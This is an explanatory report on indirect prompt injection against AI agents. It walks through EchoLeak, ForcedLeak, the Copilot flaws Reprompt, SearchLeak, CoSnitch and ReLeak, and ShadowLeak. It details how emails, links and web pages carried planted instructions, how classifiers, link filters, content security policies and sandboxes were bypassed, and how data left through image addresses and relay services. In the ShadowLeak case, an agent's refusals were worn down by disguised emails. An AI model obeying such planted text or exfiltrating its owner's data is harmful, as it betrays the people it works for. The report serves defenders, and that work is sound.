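# Data theft and shell command execution through AI agents

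## How an AI agent reads, acts and sends data out

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with software that carries out the actions it specifies. People use agents to sort mail, search company files, write and test code, and fill in web forms. This work requires access to the owner's accounts and files. The agent also has to read text written by strangers, such as incoming messages, web pages, bug reports and shared documents. A stranger can plant instructions in that text, and if the model follows them, the agent may send private data to the attacker or run a command on its owner's computer, with whatever rights the owner has given it. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, let an attacker extract data from a company's files by sending an email. The compromise of Cline, a coding agent, began with the title of a public bug report and led, through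 several steps, to the theft of a publishing token.

### One request through the loop

Suppose an office worker types "summarise today's mail" into an agent that can use her mailbox. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps followed by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a mail agent follows the same ones.

1. The software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. The context holds standing instructions from the vendor and the developer, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the environment and, at the end, the worker's request.
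2. The software converts this text into tokens, the numbered fragments on which a language model operates, and the model generates new tokens in response. These form either an answer or a tool call, a structured request for an action. Here the tool call would ask for a list of the day's messages.
3. The software carries out the tool call. It signs in to the mail server with an access token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act as the worker's account.
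4. The software appends the result, in this case the text of the messages, to the context and queries the model again.
5. The model may ask for something more, such as the contents of an attachment, and the cycle repeats. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes a single request.
6. When the model produces an answer instead of a tool call, the program displays it and waits for the worker's next message.

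An AI model only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, the model "never runs anything on its own". Another program, on the developer's machine or on Anthropic's servers, performs the action and returns the result. Every action therefore passes through ordinary software that could refuse it. Where that software runs also determines who has a record of the action. If Anthropic's servers fetch a web page, the request does not appear in the customer's own network logs.

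Outside text enters at step 4. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* instructs developers to return a tool's result in a block marked as a tool result, inside a message with the role of "user", the same role that carries the worker's request. In Codex, each new context begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a message that the agent read early on stays in the model's context at every later step, at least until the software condenses a long conversation. One of today's messages may come from a stranger, who needed only the worker's address to get text into that context.

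### Why planted instructions can work

Programs query many databases in a language called SQL. In the 1990s, attackers found that they could enter fragments of SQL into web forms and have the database run them as commands. Parameterised queries fixed this by passing the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and this mechanism does not distinguish the owner's tokens from a stranger's.

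Developers label the parts of a context. Codex uses four roles, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Vendors also train models to prioritise their instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. But the labels reach the model in the same sequence of tokens as the text they label, and it depends on the model whether it follows the ranking.

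Untrusted content is any text in an agent's context that someone other than the agent's owner could have written. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in untrusted content so that an agent reading it will follow them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who adds a line to a CV, invisible to the recruiter, that tells the recruiter's screening software to approve the application. The applicant can do this without access to the software.

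The broader term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people usually pictured a user attacking the chatbot they were talking to. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect attack, in which the hostile text comes from someone other than the user. They studied Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built on the model GPT-4. They found that text invisible to human visitors on a web page still affected Bing Chat when the user had the chat sidebar open beside the page.

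Their taxonomy has held up well. It covers text on a website or in a code repository that a search retrieves, emails that an attacker sends to a victim's assistant, text that users unwittingly paste in themselves, and instructions hidden in images. The harms they listed included data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, distorted summaries and loss of service. They already described a personal assistant that reads an attacker's email, looks up personal data and mails it out, and foresaw that it could spread the instructions to other people's inboxes like a worm. The evidence consisted of qualitative demonstrations on models that are now several generations old, which showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

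That frequency has changed a good deal. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that a model asked to summarise a hostile page had "a very good chance" of obeying it. By August 2026 Anthropic had reported a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The models were running in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where an automated check decides which actions may go ahead. Willison discusses the result in his collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. He wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any such check could catch a malicious software package that looked like a routine part of the job. An attacker's chance of success now varies widely with the model and the software around it, but trying again takes little more effort than sending another email.

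### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker can get a model to follow instructions without obtaining any data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Exfiltration means moving private data to a place an attacker can read, and an outward channel is any route by which data can leave the system.

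The mail agent meets two of the conditions through the inbox alone, since the worker's contracts and the stranger's message sit in the same folder. Permission to send mail would meet the remaining condition. So would less obvious features, such as images that load automatically or links that the user can click. Both can send data out because a web address can contain extra text, and the server that receives a request for that address can record the text.

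Users often combine these capabilities without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting tools to agents. Someone who connects a mailbox from one supplier and a web reader from another may give an agent all three capabilities, although neither supplier provided them together. A single tool can also provide all three. Willison's example is the MCP connection for the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read public bug reports that anyone may file, read private repositories, and publish proposed changes.

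Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft, whether or not the model obeys the planted instructions. Willison prefers this to filtering out hostile text, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets past a filter, even one that works 99 times in 100. He thinks the outward channel is the easiest of the three to cut, and vendors usually cut it when researchers reported such flaws in commercial products. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began to reach users in June 2026, applies the same idea by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI states that planted instructions may still reach the model and distort an answer. The company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the setting as a tool for people at elevated risk, who may accept the loss of some functions. Willison welcomed it but said it implied that ChatGPT's default settings did not robustly protect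 against a determined attacker.

Coding agents make the advice harder to follow, because most of them have a shell, the program through which people and software run text commands on a computer. An agent with unrestricted shell access can use that one tool both to read private files and to send data out, so data theft then requires only that the agent read a hostile web page or bug report. In August 2026 Willison endorsed precautions that follow from this: keeping home directories, login keys and cloud credentials out of the agent's reach, restricting its outgoing connections, monitoring it, and running it in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. The sandbox's boundaries need checking, because Codex's sandbox, for example, covers only its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools connected through MCP have to enforce their own limits.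 An owner could block the shell's network access and still leave the network open through a plugin.

### Data that leaves in an answer, and commands that run

Attackers can aim at two quite different outcomes, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

The first way private data can leave is through the text that the model generates. An example is ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's AgentForce that Sasi Levi and the security company Noma Security reported in September 2025. AgentForce is an agent that answers employees' questions about their customer records. An outsider wrote instructions for the model in a public enquiry form, and the text was saved in the customer database. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the model followed the instructions. It collected the email addresses of other prospective customers and put them in the address of an image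 in its answer. When the image loaded on the employee's screen, the request for it sent the email addresses to the outsider.

Salesforce guarded against this with an allowlist, which let its pages load images only from listed addresses. One domain on the list had expired, and the researchers registered it. Willison recounts that the leaked records turned up in the researchers' server logs. On the customer's side, the visible trace would have been a request for an image from an approved address. Salesforce later corrected the list and added a mechanism that stops the agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

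The model outputs a command as a tool call, and the surrounding software runs it under the owner's account. The damage may be complete before any answer appears on screen. A command can delete files, alter source code or install a program, none of which requires access to private data or a way to send data out. Willison's three conditions therefore test only for data theft, and an agent that doesn't meet all three can still do harm. Rules about which images may load don't stop commands. The relevant controls are those between the tool call and the shell: human approval, command filters, sandboxes and the account's permissions.

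A single attack can combine command execution and data theft, since a command may read a secret and also send it out. The risk is acute in a build pipeline, the set of automated jobs that test, package and publish software when a repository changes. These jobs often hold the tokens a company uses to publish software to its users, so the theft at Cline could affect people who had never seen the original bug report.

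### The confused deputy and least privilege

The underlying weakness is older than language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

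The customer had no right to access the billing file, and the code that produced the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the customer's, with no way to specify which one it should use for a given action. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, and the customer would have had no capability for the billing file to give it.

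An agent that reads mail is a deputy of the same kind. It acts with the worker's rights, and some of the requests in its context come from strangers. Hardy's remedy depends on keeping requests from different sources apart. A compiler can do this, but a language model cannot do it reliably, because nothing in a tool call shows whose sentence led to it. For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, since they cannot count on eliminating them. Designers should assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

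That makes the agent's permissions the main thing to get right. Under the principle of least privilege, each program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a set of university lecture slides. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege has been misused. For the request about today's mail, the agent needs to read one day's messages, but not to send or delete anything, see colleagues' inboxes, or use a shell.

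Organisations tend to grant agents more access than that. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mentions a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also warns against checking permissions only once, when the system starts, because an attacker can then exploit an outdated decision. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which rules out much of what vendors sell agents for.

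Least privilege has limits too, because some jobs require dangerous combinations of privileges. An assistant that answers mail must read private correspondence, read strangers' messages and send replies, so even with the fewest privileges it needs, it meets all of Willison's conditions. David C relays a stricter rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A stranger may not read the worker's inbox, so an agent with the stranger's message in its context may not read it either. Taken literally, the rule would require the mail agent to summarise each outside message in isolation, and it would rule out many of the conveniences people want from an agent.

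### Why familiar alerts may stay silent

Security software commonly looks for a login from an unusual place, a program that nobody approved, or a connection to an address with a bad reputation. An agent manipulated by an attacker may produce none of these signs. It signs in with a token its owner granted, the company installed it on purpose, and it routinely reads files and runs commands.

The destination may also look normal. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, by default allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of approved domains. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could have a user's files sent to one of those domains, Anthropic's own, and collect them from there, as Willison reported at the time. A monitor that looked for unknown destinations would not have flagged the transfer.

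The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent. The attacker uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Discovery is delayed because the audit log looks legitimate, with every entry recording a permitted action by a trusted agent.

Behaviour alone does not always distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers agents that employees install without permission, compares an agent with a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that runs the same script with the same shell and the same pattern of connections. Rules based only on behaviour have to flag both or neither. The study's detector told them apart by adding the identity of the remote service, which for the agent was a language model provider. This helps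 a company find agents it did not know about. It helps less when an approved agent has come under an attacker's influence, because the agent still contacts the same provider.

An ordinary log records that the worker's account sent a message, but the request that led to it, which came from a stranger's email, is in the agent's context. If nobody keeps that context, an investigator may be unable to connect the message to the email. David C therefore recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. He says failed calls may be an early warning, since attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that such logs grow very large and are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to find the few lines that matter.

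## Data leaks through the answers of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's data. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the emails, chats, files and internal web pages that she has permission to open, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's context. Only people inside the company can ask Copilot questions, but the search also covers emails she receives from outsiders.

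EchoLeak exploited this. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim only had to use the product as usual.

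By December 2026, researchers had published four more sets of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, called Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. Each time, Microsoft had safeguards against leaks, and the researchers bypassed all those that would have kept them from the data.

### EchoLeak by stages

The attack began with an email from an outside address, which the employee did not need to open. It took effect when she asked Copilot about an unrelated matter, such as the rules on parental leave, and Copilot's search returned the email among its results. The attacker could not choose her question. This kind of search typically matches stored passages to a question by meaning, so an email about one subject would turn up only for closely related questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the researchers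 therefore wrote a long email covering many subjects that employees commonly ask about. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, although Ravia does not say how often.

The email's text was now in the model's context alongside the employee's own material. It instructed the model to find the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address in the answer. The attacker did not need to know the company's secrets, because the model chose what to include. The model could draw on the conversation so far, anything Copilot had retrieved from mail and files, and background details such as the names of the user and her employer.

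In the final version of the attack, the address pointed to an image, as in the Salesforce flaw ForcedLeak, so displaying the answer was enough to send out the private text. The request for the image reached the attacker's server through a Microsoft service. The employee had asked about parental leave and read the reply.

### Why four safeguards did not stop it

Microsoft had placed a safeguard at nearly every stage of this path. The first was a classifier, a program that examines incoming text and estimates whether it contains instructions aimed at a language model. Microsoft calls such instructions a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. The classifier should have kept the email away from the model, but it failed because the email read like instructions to its recipient and did not mention AI. Ravia adds that good training data for these classifiers is scarce, while hostile text can vary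 endlessly in topic, tone and language. Companies also routinely send instructions by email, so a classifier that blocked every message telling somebody to do something would block much of their mail.

The next defence, link redaction, removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers and kept those to internal pages, so that an employee could not click on a link that sent company data to an outsider. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text that has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognised the usual form but missed a less common one. This gave the researchers a working attack, but the victim still had to click the link.

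The same filter handled images, since the Markdown syntax for images is similar to that for links, and it had the same gap. This was more serious for images because the browser would request them without the user clicking anything.

The attacker still had to get past the content security policy. A web page sends this policy to the browser to list the sites from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The browser enforces the list whatever the model writes. Copilot's policy did not include the attacker's server, so the browser did not load images from there.

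The policy listed about thirty allowed addresses, most of them belonging to Microsoft services, some of which fetch outside pages on request. The researchers found one such service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, that did not require an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. The policy could not block this server-to-server request because a content security policy governs only what the browser loads.

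ForcedLeak also ended with a request to an approved address, but that address's domain had expired. In Microsoft's case, the address belonged to a working service that the company controlled, so a check for expired or unfamiliar entries would not have flagged it.

Only the classifier failed for a reason specific to language models. The other safeguards were web filters with ordinary omissions, which programmers can correct completely once they know about them. In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) attribute the leak to the same four gaps. They propose stricter filters and content security policies. They also propose changing the design to separate the parts of a prompt by source and to grant access to data based on where a request came from.

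As far as Ravia knew, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw for every customer at once because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. The company confirmed that no customers had been affected.

### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model) for the central step of EchoLeak. A scope violation occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company determined what Copilot did with information from inside it, which made Copilot a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

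Ravia argues for a new term by analogy with older software flaws. "Buffer overflow" is a broad name for errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once engineers had singled out overflows in one region of memory, the stack, they could build a specific defence, a marker value that reveals an overflow when it changes. Ravia hopes that a narrower name than "prompt injection" will likewise lead to narrower and more effective defences.

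The definition does draw attention to the email's origin, which is more useful than its wording. EchoLeak's text could pass for a manager's request to a colleague, so a classifier would find little suspicious in it, but the sender's address showed that it came from outside. A system that tracked the origin of text could apply a firm rule to outside text, which is the idea behind the access control that Reddy and Gujral recommend.

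Such leaks are hard to prevent because people want Copilot to combine outside text with internal data. An employee who asks whether a supplier's quote fits the department's budget needs Copilot to read both the supplier's email and the budget, so a rule that kept the two apart would make the question unanswerable. The case is a violation because the stranger, through the text, chose which data to use and where to send it. The finished answer does not show who made that choice. Aim Security developed a product to detect scope violations while an application runs, but Ravia gives no figures on how well it works.

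### Links that carried a prompt

Varonis, a data security company, described the next three attacks, which began with a link instead. Copilot, like many AI products, accepted a question in its web address, so a link could open the page with the question already entered. An attacker could put a request in a link to a genuine Microsoft site and send it to a victim. When the victim opened the link, Copilot treated the request as if the signed-in user had typed it. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection.

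Unlike EchoLeak, the method requires a click. However, the attacker does not depend on a search finding the right email. The hostile text also arrives in the part of the context reserved for the user's own requests, so telling the model to distrust retrieved documents would not help.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the version for private users. Copilot generally would not fetch a web page without a plausible reason, and it could strip sensitive data from an address before fetching it. The researchers used a misleading request to get past the requirement for a reason. The check for sensitive data covered only Copilot's first web request, which Varonis thought was probably for speed.

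Once Copilot had contacted the attacker's server, the server could reply with further instructions, each based on what it had already received. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported on 14 January that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history, and that the theft continued after the user closed the chat. Varonis told Microsoft about the vulnerability in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. The attack did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

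Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, showed that a prompt in a link also worked on the search page of the enterprise version of Copilot. The researchers wrote that this surprised them because the enterprise version was supposed to have additional protection. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox and put what it found, such as the subject line of an email, in the address of an image.

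Two safeguards should have stopped this. First, Microsoft converted Copilot's answers into plain text so that the browser would show any image instruction as characters instead of loading the image. But the conversion happened only after the answer was complete, while the browser displays an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. By then, the browser had already requested the image. This is a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first.

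The other safeguard, the content security policy, failed in the same way as in EchoLeak. It allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which can fetch a picture from a given address to analyse it. When Bing's servers requested the picture, they passed the stolen text to the attacker.

According to Varonis, the attack needed all its parts. The image instruction would have become harmless text without the race condition, and the browser would have blocked the request without Bing. The attacker could reach anything the victim was allowed to read. Even an email subject line can be worth stealing, because one-time login codes often appear there and may stay valid for several minutes.

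CoSnitch followed on 18 August, again in Copilot Personal. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a link only filled in the text box, and the user still had to press Enter. An undocumented setting in the address removed that step. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's explanation of why a prompt could not run by itself.

Data left through Copilot's ordinary ability to open and summarise a web page. Copilot Personal can connect to other accounts, including Gmail and Google Drive, and in one test it retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. Varonis stresses that neither Gmail nor the permission system was at fault. The user had authorised Copilot to read her mail, and the software treated every request to do so as hers.

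CoSnitch also included a flaw that required no special link. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile page, instructions on the page could get into Copilot's long-term memory, which carries over between conversations. They stayed there until the user deleted them, even if she changed her password or reset her device. In a demonstration, an altered memory led Copilot to say that a known software flaw posed no risk.

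Microsoft received the report in December 2025 and shipped the fix about eight months later. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8, and reports that Microsoft did not explain what it had changed. The attack appears to have been limited to Copilot Personal, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data*, so a company's exposure depended mainly on whether its staff used personal accounts for work.

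### Why SearchLeak has two severity scores

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) has a severity score of 6.5 (medium) in some listings and 7.5 (high) in others. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* record lists a score of 6.5 but also labels the flaw "Critical". The label can differ from the score because it comes from a separate scale that Microsoft uses to rate flaws in its own products.

The numbers differ because of a single answer in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard method for rating flaws. For a flaw like this one, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. The part for impact is 3.595, which reflects a serious loss of confidentiality and no damage to the data or the service. The part for ease of attack is 8.22 multiplied by four factors:

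- 0.85, because the attacker can work over a network
- 0.77, because the attack is not complex
- 0.85, because the attacker needs no account
- 0.85 if the victim need not do anything, or 0.62 if she must

If the victim doesn't have to do anything, ease of attack is 3.887 and the total is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. If she has to act, ease of attack is 2.835 and the total is 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5. SearchLeak needed a click, so the correct score under the rules is 6.5.

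The source of the higher figure is less clear. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes it to the US National Vulnerability Database, which had judged that no user interaction was necessary. The Next Web disputes this, saying that the database and Microsoft both list 6.5. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-42824* also gives 6.5 as the score from NIST, which runs the database. The sources would disagree in this way if the database had revised its entry.

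STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists a base score of 7.5 with no user interaction, but its adjusted score of 5.7 belongs to the lower rating of 6.5, which suggests a mix-up. The adjustment multiplies the base score by 0.8645 because a fix exists and no attack code is known. A base score of 6.5 gives 5.7 after rounding up, while 7.5 would give 6.5.

Severity scores mostly help administrators decide what to repair first. Microsoft made this change on its own servers, so administrators had nothing to repair. The score also isn't based on how much a given employee can read, which determined how much an attacker could take.

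### ReLeak and the return of the unread email

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026 as a follow-up to EchoLeak, described three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It came from the same team, which had become Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks acquired Aim Security. The victim did not have to open the attacker's email, click on anything or approve a permission (Nexo Causal, 2026). As in EchoLeak, Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question and followed the instructions in it. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks.

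*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three ways the data then left. In one, the browser loaded an image through Bing. The image's address contained the private text, and Bing passed that text to the attacker's server.

Another method used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The model saved a file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's systems later processed the file in the background, which sent the data out. Safeguards on the displayed answer could not stop this leak because it did not depend on the answer.

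The remaining route went through the code interpreter, a feature that lets Copilot write and run small programs in a sandbox. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had documented the sandbox as having no network access, but the researchers ran code that sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

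Cato reported all three routes between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter, the most direct route, on 17 September, four to seven weeks after Cato reported it. It fixed the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, roughly three to four months after the reports.

| Attack | Entry point | Outward channel | Action by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image, through Teams | An unrelated question to Copilot |
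| Reprompt | Link containing a prompt | Copilot's web requests | One click |
| SearchLeak | Link containing a prompt | Image, through Bing | One click |
| CoSnitch, data theft | Link containing a prompt | Copilot's web requests | One click |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Image, through Bing | An unrelated question to Copilot |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Link in a file that Copilot created | An unrelated question to Copilot |
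| ReLeak, code | Email | Program run in the sandbox | An unrelated question to Copilot |

### Single routes or the whole class

Neither Microsoft nor the researchers who found these flaws reported an attack on a real customer through them. Microsoft's record for SearchLeak lists exploitation as "No". Varonis had seen no evidence of anyone using CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Microsoft's statement carries some weight because it operates the servers through which most of the stolen data would have passed. The researchers' statements carry less because they could see only their own tests and their own customers' systems.

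The two sides disagree about how much progress has been made. Faisal quotes Cato as saying, a year and a half after EchoLeak became public, that "too little progress has been made". Cato and Varonis both sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in a bleak assessment. Published flaws are also a skewed sample, since researchers rarely write up attempts that Microsoft's safeguards blocked.

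Microsoft uses several layers of defense against indirect prompt injection so that no single safeguard has to be perfect, according to a July 2025 post by its Security Response Center. To prevent injections, it gives the model standing instructions and uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it. It also runs classifiers to detect injections that get past these measures. Because Microsoft assumes that some will still succeed, it designs its products to limit the harm through access permissions, requests for the user's consent and firm blocks on known methods of exfiltration.

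On this view, an email that gets past the classifier has not yet done any damage. The approach suits Copilot, which has to read both private files and email from strangers to be useful. Microsoft can therefore remove only one of Willison's three conditions, the ability to send data out.

Layers multiply protection only if they fail independently and somewhat randomly. If four such layers each stopped nine attempts in ten, one attempt in ten thousand would get through. But a filter that misses a certain form of link misses it every time, so an attacker who has found a lasting gap in each layer can get through on nearly every attempt. A language model makes the gaps easier to combine because it will write its output in whatever form the instructions specify, including the form that the next filter misses.

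On the published record, Microsoft has mostly closed one route at a time. EchoLeak sent data out through a Teams service that fetched outside addresses, and a year later SearchLeak did so through Bing. When Varonis published SearchLeak in June 2026, it warned that any approved site that fetches addresses on request could be used to send data out, and it advised a review of the whole list of approved sites. Within ten weeks Cato had reported ReLeak, which also used Bing, and Microsoft closed that leak in November. It is unclear from the published accounts whether ReLeak used the same Bing function as SearchLeak. In either case, an approved Microsoft service was still relaying data to outsiders after two public warnings about the same weakness.

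The EchoLeak fix could hardly have prevented Reprompt, which affected a different product and used a different entry point. Varonis also reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before the Reprompt fix had arrived. The sequence is therefore not quite as damning as some coverage suggested, such as The Next Web's claim in June that each disclosure had bypassed protections the previous fix should have established.

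Some of the problem comes from new features. Each ability that Copilot gained, such as creating files or running code, gave data another way to leave, which the feature's developers had to anticipate. A more general fix would be to stop every part of Copilot from contacting addresses that the model has composed from private data, whether through an image, a file or a program, though users would lose some images and live links. Microsoft could instead try to keep outside text from directing the model, as Reddy and Gujral propose, but ReLeak began with the same kind of unread email as EchoLeak. By December 2026 the known routes were closed and the general weakness remained.

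### Records a customer could have checked

Most of these attacks left part of their trail on Microsoft's servers, where customers could not see it. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the employee's browser sent a request to Teams or Bing, and the Microsoft service then contacted the attacker, so only the connection to Microsoft was visible on the customer's network. The full address of the browser's request contained the stolen text, and the browser's history or network logs might preserve it. But web traffic is encrypted, so a company that does not decrypt and inspect it would have recorded only the name of the site.

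The best evidence of a SearchLeak attack was the link itself, which contained an unusually long query with instructions in it. Filters that judge a link by its site's reputation would probably have let it through because it led to a real Microsoft domain. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advised administrators to look for such links and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. It also recommended reviewing what each employee was allowed to read, which would limit the damage from any similar flaw. A company could search old emails and chat messages for SearchLeak links even after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

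Reprompt and CoSnitch left fewer traces. Copilot itself contacted the attacker's server, and the request looked like the many others it makes to summarise web pages. In Reprompt, even the original link did not reveal what the attacker took, because the later instructions came from the attacker's server. The opening click might appear in a browser's history. For the memory flaw in CoSnitch, Varonis says the only record was the list of saved memories in Copilot's settings, which few users look at. Changing passwords and signing out of all sessions, the usual response, does not clear this list, so anyone who suspects such an attack should check it.

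With EchoLeak and the email-based ReLeak attacks, the hostile message would have remained in the mailbox unless someone deleted it, but it would have been hard to find. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but the EchoLeak researchers could make it omit their email, so an employee who checked the sources would not have seen it. For the file route in ReLeak, a customer could also have searched documents created by Copilot for links to unfamiliar sites.

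Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, keeps an audit log of Copilot interactions, including references to the files and messages that Copilot used. An investigator could search the log for a mismatch, such as an email from outside the organization that Copilot retrieved for a question about parental leave. The investigator could then read that email and examine Copilot's answer and any web address in it. The mismatch alone would not prove an attack, because searches often return irrelevant messages.

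## Hosted agents that sent data from the provider's own servers

When Copilot leaked data through an image, the employee's browser made the request, so her company could have recorded it. Deep Research, a mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT, opens web pages from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's browser. OpenAI launched it in February 2025 to write detailed reports, which it does after reading websites and documents for five to thirty minutes. Users can also connect it to accounts such as Gmail and GitHub. In September 2025 the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, a zero-click attack in which Deep Research read private mail and sent personal details to an outside server.

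### ShadowLeak by stages

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on a user who has connected Gmail and allowed web search. That setup meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

1. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email about a staff matter. It contained instructions for the agent, which formatting could hide from a human reader.
2. The mailbox also held a genuine message from the personnel department with an employee's name and home address.
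3. The user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail and collect information about a process for new employees. The agent read both messages.
4. Following the attacker's instructions, the agent put the name and home address into a web address on the attacker's server and opened it. ChatGPT did not ask for confirmation, and nothing about the request appeared on screen.

The researchers needed several rounds of attempts to reach this result. The agent refused plain requests to send personal data to an outside address, and several disguised ones. When it came across a suspicious web address, it searched for information about the address instead of opening it. Later versions of the email got the agent to open the address, but it sometimes left out the personal data. ChatGPT displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers work out why each attempt had failed.

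The successful email looked like office correspondence and falsely claimed that the action was authorised and safe. According to Radware, the software that made the web request did not detect the personal data because the model had already changed its form. OpenAI limited the addresses from which ChatGPT could load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints part of the email and reports a 50% success rate for the same user request. Neither company states the number of trials, and Radware had several versions of the email, so the two figures may come from different tests.

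Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

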